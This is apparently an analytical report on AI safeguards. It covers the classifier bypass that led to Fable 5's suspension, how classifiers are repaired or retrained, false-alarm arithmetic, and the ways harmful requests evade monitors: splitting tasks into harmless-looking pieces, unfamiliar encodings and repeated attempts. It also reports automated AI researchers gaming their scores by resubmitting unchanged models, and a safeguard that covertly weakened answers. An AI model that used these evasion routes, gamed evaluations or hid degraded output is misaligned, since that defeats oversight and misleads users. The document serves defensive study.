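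When OpenAI launched its programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could apply on behalf of whole teams. Ordinary users had access to the model's advanced hacking abilities by default, but frequent users of these abilities had to verify their identity to keep access. OpenAI still monitored approved users and prohibited them from stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorisation.

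The programme now has two levels. The first, Daybreak Blue, applies only to an approved person or organisation using a particular model and product. The second, Daybreak Red, is a separate approval required for specialist models. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has listed, so a stolen password alone shouldn't be enough to use it from elsewhere.

Anthropic relaxes its safeguards one subject at a time. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards. It now has separate verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. As of September, approved life-science organisations could use Mythos 5.1 with fewer biology restrictions, while the cybersecurity programme offered Opus 5 and was due to add Mythos 5.1 soon.

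Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.1's abilities to all its large business customers through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes for a person to review. Customers benefit from the stronger model but can't ask it for whatever they like.

Developers have a good reason to check credentials outside the model. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. An attacker can type "I am an authorised tester" as easily as a real tester can, but faking an organisation's approval takes more work.

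Trusted access also makes broad classifiers easier to justify. If the professionals who most need a dangerous ability can get it through verification, false positives do less harm on average to the remaining users. This works only if the programme reaches those professionals. An independent researcher may have no organisation to vouch for them, and some companies can't accept the conditions. For example, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days to investigate attacks and false alarms, so customers that can't let their data be stored can't use these models. They can still use Opus 5, a capable but weaker model without this requirement.

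## Updating a classifier compared with retraining the model

A classifier is separate from the model it guards, so a developer should be able to fix the classifier faster than it could retrain the model. This was tested in June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic to fix a bypass of Fable 5's hacking classifiers or withdraw the model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and by Thursday researchers at Amazon had found a way past its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

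Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

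Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Fable or Mythos models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

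Ninety minutes is too short to train, test and release a new classifier, let alone a new version of a large model. In that time, a developer can only take blunt measures, such as lowering a classifier's threshold, sending all requests on a subject to another model or switching the product off.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

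### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave the Amazon researchers nothing they couldn't have got from less capable models. Many of the less capable models it tested, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had only got through requests that were probably harmless and that the classifiers blocked as a safety margin.

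Many security experts took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he argued that only the Mythos models could turn such a demonstration into a fully automated attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's findings after Anthropic shared them with her and saw ordinary defensive work and no sign of mass exploitation.

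Officials were more concerned about the model behind the classifiers. One told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so a more extensive bypass could expose abilities that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lack. A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's reaction, saying the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have fixed it or paused access.

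At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, denied that Jassy's call was the basis for the order. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

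Anthropic's comparison is convincing about what the Amazon researchers obtained. If a small, widely available model can write the same exploit, the bypass gave an attacker almost no extra capability. But the comparison doesn't show how much further someone could have pushed the same method. Anthropic's best evidence on that is that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June. Before the launch, its own teams, private firms and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

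### The new hacking classifier and its cost

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion is weaker evidence than a published evaluation would be.

The controls lasted 18 days, so the repair took roughly that long at most. Anthropic did not say separately how long it took to build and test the classifier, and some of the delay was political. Herrera and Nolan report that talks in Washington had already reached an impasse by 16 June.

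Retraining would have been an awkward remedy even if it had been just as fast, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights. A new classifier could apply to Fable 5 alone, but training the shared weights to stop finding such vulnerabilities would also have made Mythos 5 less useful to the organisations that use it to find and patch flaws, unless Anthropic kept separate weights for each product.

But the repair made Fable 5 worse for some ordinary users. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. In mid-June, Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic itself had described the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work before blocking it. It has since restored at least some of this help in a later model, Fable 5.1, which can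 search source code for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also has to be ready to repeat the exercise. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the department, in its letter lifting the controls, reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

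### Narrowing the biology classifier

Fable 5's biology classifier had the opposite fault. At launch it blocked almost all biology queries, so someone who wanted help understanding a blood test could be routed to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower version of the classifier on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. The team had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from internal and external experts. It then generated training data from the new constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests and on dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

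Writing such rules is hard because legitimate biology can look alarming. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A rule against work with toxins and pathogens would block both kinds of work.

In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. It mainly helps students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

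The 85% figure measures only how often the classifier triggers, which a higher threshold alone could also have reduced. Anthropic attributes the drop to the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which is plausible given the rewritten rules. To confirm this, outsiders would need to know what share of harmful requests the old and new versions each miss.

This update took about as long as OpenAI needed to replace GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2. Neither period measures only repair time, but they suggest that changing a classifier is not always much faster than changing a model. Anthropic could tighten its hacking classifier within 18 days partly because it accepted more false alarms. Removing false alarms in biology without letting dangerous requests through took longer. The clearer advantage of the classifier was that people could use Fable 5 for other subjects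 while the biology work continued, except during the weeks of the suspension.

### Adapting a classifier from one example

Both of Anthropic's updates involved reviews and other delays as well as technical work. An older experiment, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), isolated the technical step by testing how well a classifier could learn to block a whole type of jailbreak after a single example. The models it used are now obsolete, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest.

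The researchers chose six known types of jailbreak and gave their system one successful example of each. A language model summarised the strategy behind each example, then tried to write variants in the same style that asked for other harmful things, making 1,000 attempts per type. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a version of Meta's classifier, on the results and on harmless requests from real ChatGPT users. They used it to screen requests to GPT-4o and two smaller models, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as many harmless requests as before.

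After this training, the success rate of the same types of attack fell by 99.6% on average. The success rate of modified attacks, such as messages in a code that the classifier hadn't encountered, fell by 93.6%. The modified attacks therefore kept 16 times as much of their original success rate as the known ones (6.4% compared with 0.4%). Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5 is also for a known attack, the technique that Amazon reported. An attacker who learns that a technique no longer works will try to modify it.

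Much of the improvement came from the invented variants. When the researchers trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. They also had a model write text-matching filters, which cut the success of known attacks more than fifteenfold but were much less effective against modified ones.

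The fine-tuned classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than the original. But the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection, and Peng and colleagues suspected that the classifier had partly adapted to it. A product's users ask for a much wider range of things, such as the coding requests to Fable 5 that drew the extra flags.

A fast repair also depends on someone noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a later check could recognise successful jailbreaks, though perhaps not in time to withhold the answers. In practice, attackers may use a jailbreak for weeks before the developer finds out:

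total exposure = time to notice + time to repair

Suppose the developer notices a fault after 30 days. Repairing it in 18 days instead of 60 reduces the total exposure from 90 days to 48. The repair takes 70% less time, but exposure falls by less than half. Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days of Fable 5's launch and reported it, which kept the detection time short.

Peng and colleagues therefore don't recommend relying only on rapid repair when a single answer could cause great harm. Rapid repair suits dangers that require many successful exchanges, because the developer may be able to act before the attacker has finished. They also warn that attackers who know how the system learns could design attacks to exploit it.

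### Automating the retraining

Retraining may be getting faster too. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that fine-tunes models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later applied a similar idea to ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks.

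For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel as automated researchers. Each read earlier studies, proposed a training method and wrote the code. A separate monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. Each researcher then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, checked the model's score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. At about $4 an hour per researcher, a full search for one fault would cost at most about $960, plus the graphics processors.

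Chen and colleagues measured progress on each test as

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 90% would have closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. The results of three to five tests per fault were combined with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that failed to improve even one test got an overall score of zero.

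According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

On the seven faults for which human researchers had also proposed methods, the automated researchers beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the automated researchers, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts while the humans submitted one-shot proposals. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the chosen method is.

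These experiments used models with only a few billion weights, so a trial on an early version of Opus 4.8 is more relevant to commercial products. That version had gone through some initial safety-related training but little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours to find one that would reduce all ten faults together. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% may be an overestimate because the researchers chose the best set by its score on that same audit. Large improvements are also easier to find in a barely aligned model than in a finished product, where the developer has to correct one remaining fault without disturbing everything else.

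Chen and colleagues checked for side effects, but not very strictly. On the small models, they rejected a method only if its whole margin of error fell below the original model's result on a test of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Small losses could therefore pass, as could losses in abilities they didn't test. Correcting one fault can worsen another, so in the Opus trial they rejected training data that significantly worsened any of the ten faults, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

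The automated researchers also cheated sometimes. The monitoring system caught this in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the researcher resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 attempts was included in the reported results.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about honest mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that much alignment research is hard to check, so automated work could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing faults with established tests. Their approach helps much less with a fault that nobody knows how to measure.

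### Choosing between the two repairs

The 60-hour trial suggests that finding a way to retrain a model need not take months, but it doesn't include the work of releasing the result. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to some jailbreaks, which shows why a developer has to test the whole model again after retraining. After a classifier update, the developer mainly has to check what the classifier now catches and what it wrongly flags.

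The type of fault may matter more than how quickly it can be repaired. A classifier can stop Fable 5 from helping with an exploit while Mythos 5 continues to help approved defenders. But several of the faults in Chen and colleagues' experiment, such as hallucination and false confidence, affect answers that users legitimately want. A classifier might detect these bad answers, but it can't write better ones, so the system would need another model without the fault.

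| | Updating a classifier | Retraining the model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 18 days at most for Fable 5's hacking classifier; 59 days from launch to the narrower biology classifier | About 60 hours to find a partial fix for an early Opus 4.8, before release testing; nearly two months to replace GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Cost | New training data and tests, then computing power for every exchange (about 1% extra in Anthropic's January 2026 design) | Training and a new round of tests for the whole model, but no extra computing per request |
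| Side effects | Can flag more harmless requests, as in Fable 5's coding tasks; leaves the model's own abilities intact | Can weaken unrelated abilities or introduce new faults |
| Reversibility | The developer can restore the old classifier and keep the same model | The developer can restore the old weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, but loses the update's other improvements |
| Coverage | Works only where the classifier runs and recognises the problem; can block or reroute an answer but not improve it | Affects every answer from the new weights, though the correction may fail in situations unlike the training data |

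## False alarms and undisclosed switches

Anthropic repaired Fable 5's hacking classifier quickly in June 2026 partly because the company accepted more false alarms. Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms because the harms it is meant to detect are rare.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. (Anthropic's January 2026 system flagged about the same share of all traffic.) The classifier then flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct.

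Researchers call this share precision. If p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Catching every harmful exchange would raise precision in this example only to 17%, because the 500 false alarms would remain. For half the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 10,500 harmless exchanges. If the harm became ten times rarer, the same classifier's precision would fall to about 2%. A good classifier can therefore have low precision when the harm is rare, but low precision is still a good reason not to treat one flag as proof that a user meant harm.

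### From one exchange to a whole session

A false-positive rate per exchange looks much smaller than the same problem measured per session. If false alarms strike at random, then over n harmless exchanges

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a session of 50 exchanges has about a 5% chance of at least one. An AI agent that makes 500 requests during a long programming task has a 39% chance.

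In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because a file that triggers one stays in the conversation and may trigger another. At the same rate per exchange, clustered alarms disrupt fewer sessions than independent ones would, but they disrupt each affected session more often.

The same formula can convert Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, into a flag rate per exchange. If exactly 5% of sessions had a fallback, the rate was about 0.1% per exchange if a typical session contained 50 exchanges, and about 1% if it contained five. Anyone comparing two products needs to know whether each company is quoting a rate per session or per exchange.

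A switch can also outlast the exchange that caused it, since Anthropic's apps don't switch back automatically. If 0.1% of exchanges are flagged and the user never switches back, the weaker model writes about 2.5% of the answers over 50 exchanges, or 25 times the flag rate.

Averages conceal even larger differences between users. In this invented example, security work accounts for 1% of exchanges and most of the false alarms:

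| | Security work | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 0.01% |
| False alarms | 400 | 99 |
| Chance of a false alarm in 50 exchanges | 87% | 0.5% |

The overall false-positive rate is still 0.05%. Most users would never encounter the classifier, but a security engineer would encounter it in nearly every long session.

### The safety margin and who pays for it

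Developers cause many of these false alarms on purpose. Anthropic divides hacking requests into harmless ones, ambiguous ones such as finding vulnerabilities, and clearly dangerous ones such as building a chain of exploits. Its classifiers block the ambiguous and dangerous requests. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

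The margin catches more harmful requests and also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets past the classifier may reach only the probably harmless material in the margin. Anthropic classified the Amazon researchers' bypass as a minor jailbreak of this kind.

In practice, the margin gave Anthropic less slack than this suggests, because the company blocked the bypass anyway after the government restricted Fable 5. If outsiders treat every breach of the margin as a failure, the developer has to block those breaches too, which causes even more false alarms.

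The margin mostly burdens people whose ordinary work resembles forbidden work. Anthropic accepted their frustration so that it could make Fable 5's other abilities widely available. In effect, novelists got the model sooner because biologists and security engineers got a worse version of it. This tradeoff is uneven but may be reasonable, since a flagged user still gets Opus 4.8, which would have been Anthropic's best public model if it had held Fable 5 back.

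Biologists initially had the widest margin, and the August update that cut their fallbacks by about 85% still left professional research largely restricted.

Much of the public evidence on false alarms in security work comes from complaints about OpenAI's Codex. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a developer's blog, Vaughan counts at least ten reports of false alarms filed between April and July 2026, disproportionately by security professionals and infrastructure engineers. One user complained that the classifiers for GPT-5.6 made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive work. Another reported that false alarms had also blocked the identity check for trusted access, a programme meant to spare people doing defensive work from false alarms.

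*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a user who reported being flagged in April while reorganising user-interface code, without having asked for anything related to security. Another user was flagged while preparing a machine-learning model for a competition. In July, an update caused Guardian, an automated reviewer that checks the Codex agent's actions, to treat ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old version four days later.

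These are users' accounts, collected by one blogger, and ten complaints can't show how often false alarms happen. Users may also be wrong about what triggered a flag. Anthropic's admission that its June classifier flags harmless coding requests more often is stronger evidence. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic shortly before the launch, described Fable 5's safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy".

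### The Codex switches of February 2026

A false alarm is easier to deal with if the user knows about it. In February 2026, some Codex users who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex found that GPT-5.2 was answering them.

One of them described the discovery in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News. On 12 February, Codex worked normally in the morning, then suddenly became much slower, and its answers felt different. The user turned on Codex's detailed logs and found an answer labelled with the name of a GPT-5.2 model. The same thing apparently happened again on another day, even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI by then.

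The slowness alone would have proved little. One user complained on launch day in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the new model was about three times slower than its predecessor. The log was much better evidence, but most people have no reason to read logs.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* documentation acknowledges that its monitors may flag work unrelated to security. When OpenAI wrote this, only an early test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice after a switch, so OpenAI had started rerouting people before most versions of Codex could display one. It promised notices in all versions within days.

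The documentation doesn't explain what went wrong on 12 February or give the number of people affected. One commenter on Hacker News blamed a bug that OpenAI appeared to have fixed, but OpenAI's page doesn't mention one. The user's log shows that a switch took place, but it's unclear whether the switch was a mistake because the post doesn't describe the work. The switch after verification is better evidence of an error, since OpenAI had told affected users that they could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining trusted access.

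OpenAI's only statement about scale was a forecast that the measures would affect "a very small portion of traffic", which doesn't show how badly they affected each person. At the time, OpenAI was making many rerouting decisions for whole accounts. If it wrongly rerouted one account in a thousand, about 0.1% of traffic would go to the wrong model, but the owners of those accounts would lose their chosen model for all their requests.

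OpenAI asked users to report mistaken switches through a feedback command, but only people who had noticed a switch could do this. It had disclosed that it might reroute requests but often didn't tell users when it did. ChatGPT users had similarly complained the previous September that the distress router switched models without notice.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, users could see when a request about hacking or biology went to Opus 4.8. But if the classifiers detected work on frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, Fable 5 still answered, and Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful without telling the user. A user who got poor advice might have blamed the question or the model's limits.

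Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It also argued that enforcing its rules this way would avoid helping the developers most willing to break them.

Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman quotes four critics, whose objections differ:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" that Anthropic could secretly withdraw a tool he used for his work. He considered the policy anti-science and therefore bad for safety.
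- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that "secret sabotage" made it more believable that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour.
- Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others. The frontier would still advance, and power would become more unequal.
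- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the safeguards would hinder people who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. He expected the concentration of these abilities to slow science.

Lambert's complaint is largely about secrecy, so a notice would partly answer it. Howard's and Neyshabur's complaints would apply just as much to an open refusal. Howard's is the harder of the two to answer, because Anthropic needs to explain why research it considers dangerous for others is safer when Anthropic does it. The company could argue that it takes more care than its competitors, but they have little reason to accept that.

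Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). From that week, Anthropic would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and would give outside developers using the API a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. The government's order took Fable 5 offline on 12 June, so the new arrangement had little time to operate before July.

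Anthropic also explained in the statement why it had hidden the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic believed this would let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

### Secrecy against notice

Anthropic's concern about probing is sound, because notices let an attacker see whether each attempt triggered the classifier. The attacker can then change a few words, try again and gradually learn where the boundary lies. A developer who expects this has to flag more of the harmless requests near the boundary. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives.

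But secrecy gives less protection against a well-funded competitor, presumably the kind of user this restriction was meant to stop. The system card had already revealed that the restriction existed, so such a company could look for a suspicious drop in quality. It could give Fable 5 engineering problems the company had already solved, or compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models. These tests take more work than reading a notice, so secrecy would slow the company down, but the company could afford them far more easily than an academic researcher could.

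Secrecy also affects many people whose answers were never weakened. Suppose the stronger model's answer is worth 1 unit and the weaker model's 0.7, as before, and a hidden safeguard weakens 300 answers in a million, for a loss of 90 units. A visible safeguard that has to flag ten times as many requests to stop the same misuse would lose 900. But if 10,000 of the million exchanges involve AI development, the hidden safeguard gives the users behind all of them reason to doubt what they receive. If that doubt reduces the value of each answer by more than about 8%, perhaps because users spend time checking it, secrecy is the worse policy. The numbers are invented, but the people who worry about a hidden safeguard could easily outnumber those whose answers it weakens.

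This doubt is hard to remove because models give poor answers for many reasons. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that changes Anthropic quietly made to its programming tool, Claude Code, had made it worse. Someone who gets a bad answer about training a model can't easily tell whether a safeguard or an ordinary fault caused it.

Hidden errors are also harder to correct, because users can't report a weakened answer they don't know about. A biologist who gets a fallback notice can complain that the question was harmless, and Anthropic can use the complaint to improve the classifier. Without such notices, Anthropic would have had to find its mistakes through its own checks, and outsiders would have had no good way to test its claim of very few false positives.

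The consequences are worse for researchers who measure what models can do. Suppose an evaluator tests Fable 5 on 200 AI development tasks, and it would normally solve 80% of them. A hidden safeguard flags 60 of the tasks and halves the success rate on those. The evaluator measures 68% and may conclude that the model is less capable than it is. This matters for safety because governments and institutes test models partly to learn how much the models could speed up AI research. If the switch were visible, the evaluator could report the 60 tasks separately.

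The problem would not necessarily be visible in logs. In the Codex case, a user who checked the logs could find GPT-5.2 listed there. With Fable 5's original safeguard, the logs would presumably have listed Fable 5, which would have been correct because Fable 5 wrote the weakened answer. An evaluator needs to know about any deliberate change to the answer as well as which model produced it.

This information also has to be available to software, because nobody watches the screen during thousands of automated tests. OpenAI includes the answering model in its API logs, and Vaughan advises companies with legal record-keeping duties to allow for Codex sessions that ran on a different model than the one configured. If a research team publishes results from such a session and recorded only the model it requested, it may attribute GPT-5.2's work to GPT-5.3-Codex, and anyone who tries to reproduce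 the results may get different ones.

A developer can tell users and evaluators which model answered and the general subject of the flagged request without explaining exactly what triggered the flag. That is enough for most purposes. Attackers can still use these notices to probe the classifier, but the developer can make probing expensive, as Anthropic has done by charging for some blocked requests.

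## Harmful requests that classifiers and routers miss

A user may complain when a classifier flags a harmless request, but someone who gets help with a harmful one has no reason to report it. Developers therefore learn about false negatives mostly by reviewing old traffic and paying people to attack their systems.

### Why harmful requests get through

Some harmful requests fall outside the rules a classifier learned from. Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's hacking classifiers cover excludes fraud without malware, automated website scraping and cryptocurrency wallet theft. Other classifiers block some of these activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider all of them harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, often found it much easier to get past safeguards on subjects other than biological weapons. Some systems answered certain malicious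 requests without any jailbreak, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

Other requests are covered by the rules, but their purpose isn't clear from the text. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own network, may need the same exploit as a criminal. If 95 of every 100 people who send an identical request are honest, the classifier must either let five attackers through or stop 95 honest users.

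Anthropic's policy allows many lower-risk requests from ordinary users, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. An attacker may therefore get such a scan even when the classifier is working as intended.

An attacker can also divide harmful work into pieces that look harmless. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of testing. Anthropic reports that the testers claimed 11 possible breaches, one of which was permitted work. In the other ten, they had split a hacking task into defensive or educational requests that the rules allow. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal.

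Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers needed a second, less capable model to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have achieved comparable results without Fable 5.1, but it reports no test of this. If Anthropic is right, the uplift was small. The result still shows that judging one conversation at a time can miss a plan split across several.

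Classifiers can also miss harmful requests in unfamiliar languages and formats. AISI warns that an attacker and a capable model may be able to communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The problem can get worse when a developer upgrades the main model but keeps the old classifier. Across the models in one public attack competition, AISI found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

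Routers can also leave a dangerous request with the stronger model, or flag it but send it to the wrong model. For example, if Fable 5.1's classifiers mislabelled a hacking request as biology, it would go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 is much better at writing exploits. Opus 5's own hacking classifiers might then catch the request.

Measurements of such mistakes are scarce. The closest is from the ExploitBench test of Fable 5, where the classifiers missed three of 410 attempts (0.7%) entirely. But nobody was trying to evade them, and the attempts were long sessions of openly offensive work. A router with dozens of chances to detect an attack should miss fewer than one that has to decide after a single message.

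### When two safeguards fail together

Developers use several safeguards partly because one may catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same requests:

chance that both miss = m1 × c

Here m1 is the share of harmful requests that one safeguard misses, and c is the share of those that the other safeguard also misses. If each safeguard misses 5% of harmful requests overall, the combined result can vary by a factor of 20:

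| How the errors overlap | c | Harmful requests that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5% | 0.25% |
| Considerable overlap | 40% | 2% |
| The same errors | 100% | 5% |

The second safeguard removes 95% of the remaining misses if its errors are independent of the first's, but if both safeguards miss the same requests, it catches nothing new and still adds cost and false alarms.

Several of the causes above tend to produce the same errors in different safeguards. Two classifiers trained from the same constitution will probably both miss a harm that the constitution omits, and two small models may both misclassify requests in a rare language. Requests with a hidden purpose look innocent to every safeguard that reads only the text. A developer can make errors more independent by giving the safeguards different information. Anthropic does this by combining a classifier that reads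 text with a probe that reads the model's activations.

A model and an external classifier can make the same mistakes, even though they are separate programs. After a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals doesn't disable the safeguards outside it, according to SecurityWeek. That is true of how the system is built, but a disguised request that fools the model may also fool the classifier. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the researcher's examples and that the rest contained only public information. Its wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get dangerous content. The review is reassuring, but it could find only the misuse that Anthropic's methods recognise.

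Safeguards whose errors are independent on ordinary traffic may fail together under attack. Once attackers find wording that gets past one safeguard, they can keep that wording and adjust the rest of the request until it gets past the next. Developers therefore need to measure c on successful attacks as well as on a random sample of harmful requests.

### Repeated attempts and account review

A low miss rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If the miss rate is m, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − m)^n, the same formula as for false alarms over a session.

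With a miss rate of 1%, an attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Cutting the miss rate to 0.25% lowers that chance to 22%, but it rises to 92% over 1,000 tries. To keep the chance below 5% over 100 tries, the developer would need a miss rate of about 0.05%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a classifier always gives the same message the same score, sending that message 100 times achieves no more than sending it once, so the formula can overstate the danger from an attacker who just repeats a message. It can also understate the danger from a skilled attacker who learns from each failure.

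Developers can limit the number of attempts by closing accounts that are repeatedly flagged. At a 1% miss rate, closing an account at its tenth flag cuts an attacker's chance of at least one success from 63% to just under 10%. An attacker with 20 accounts has about an 87% chance, so developers also have to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

Reviewing an account also helps with harm spread over many exchanges, because weak evidence can add up. Imagine that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that a certain type of request is three times as common among attackers as among other users. One such request raises the chance that its sender is an attacker to only about three in 10,000. After eight independent requests of this type, the chance is about 40%:

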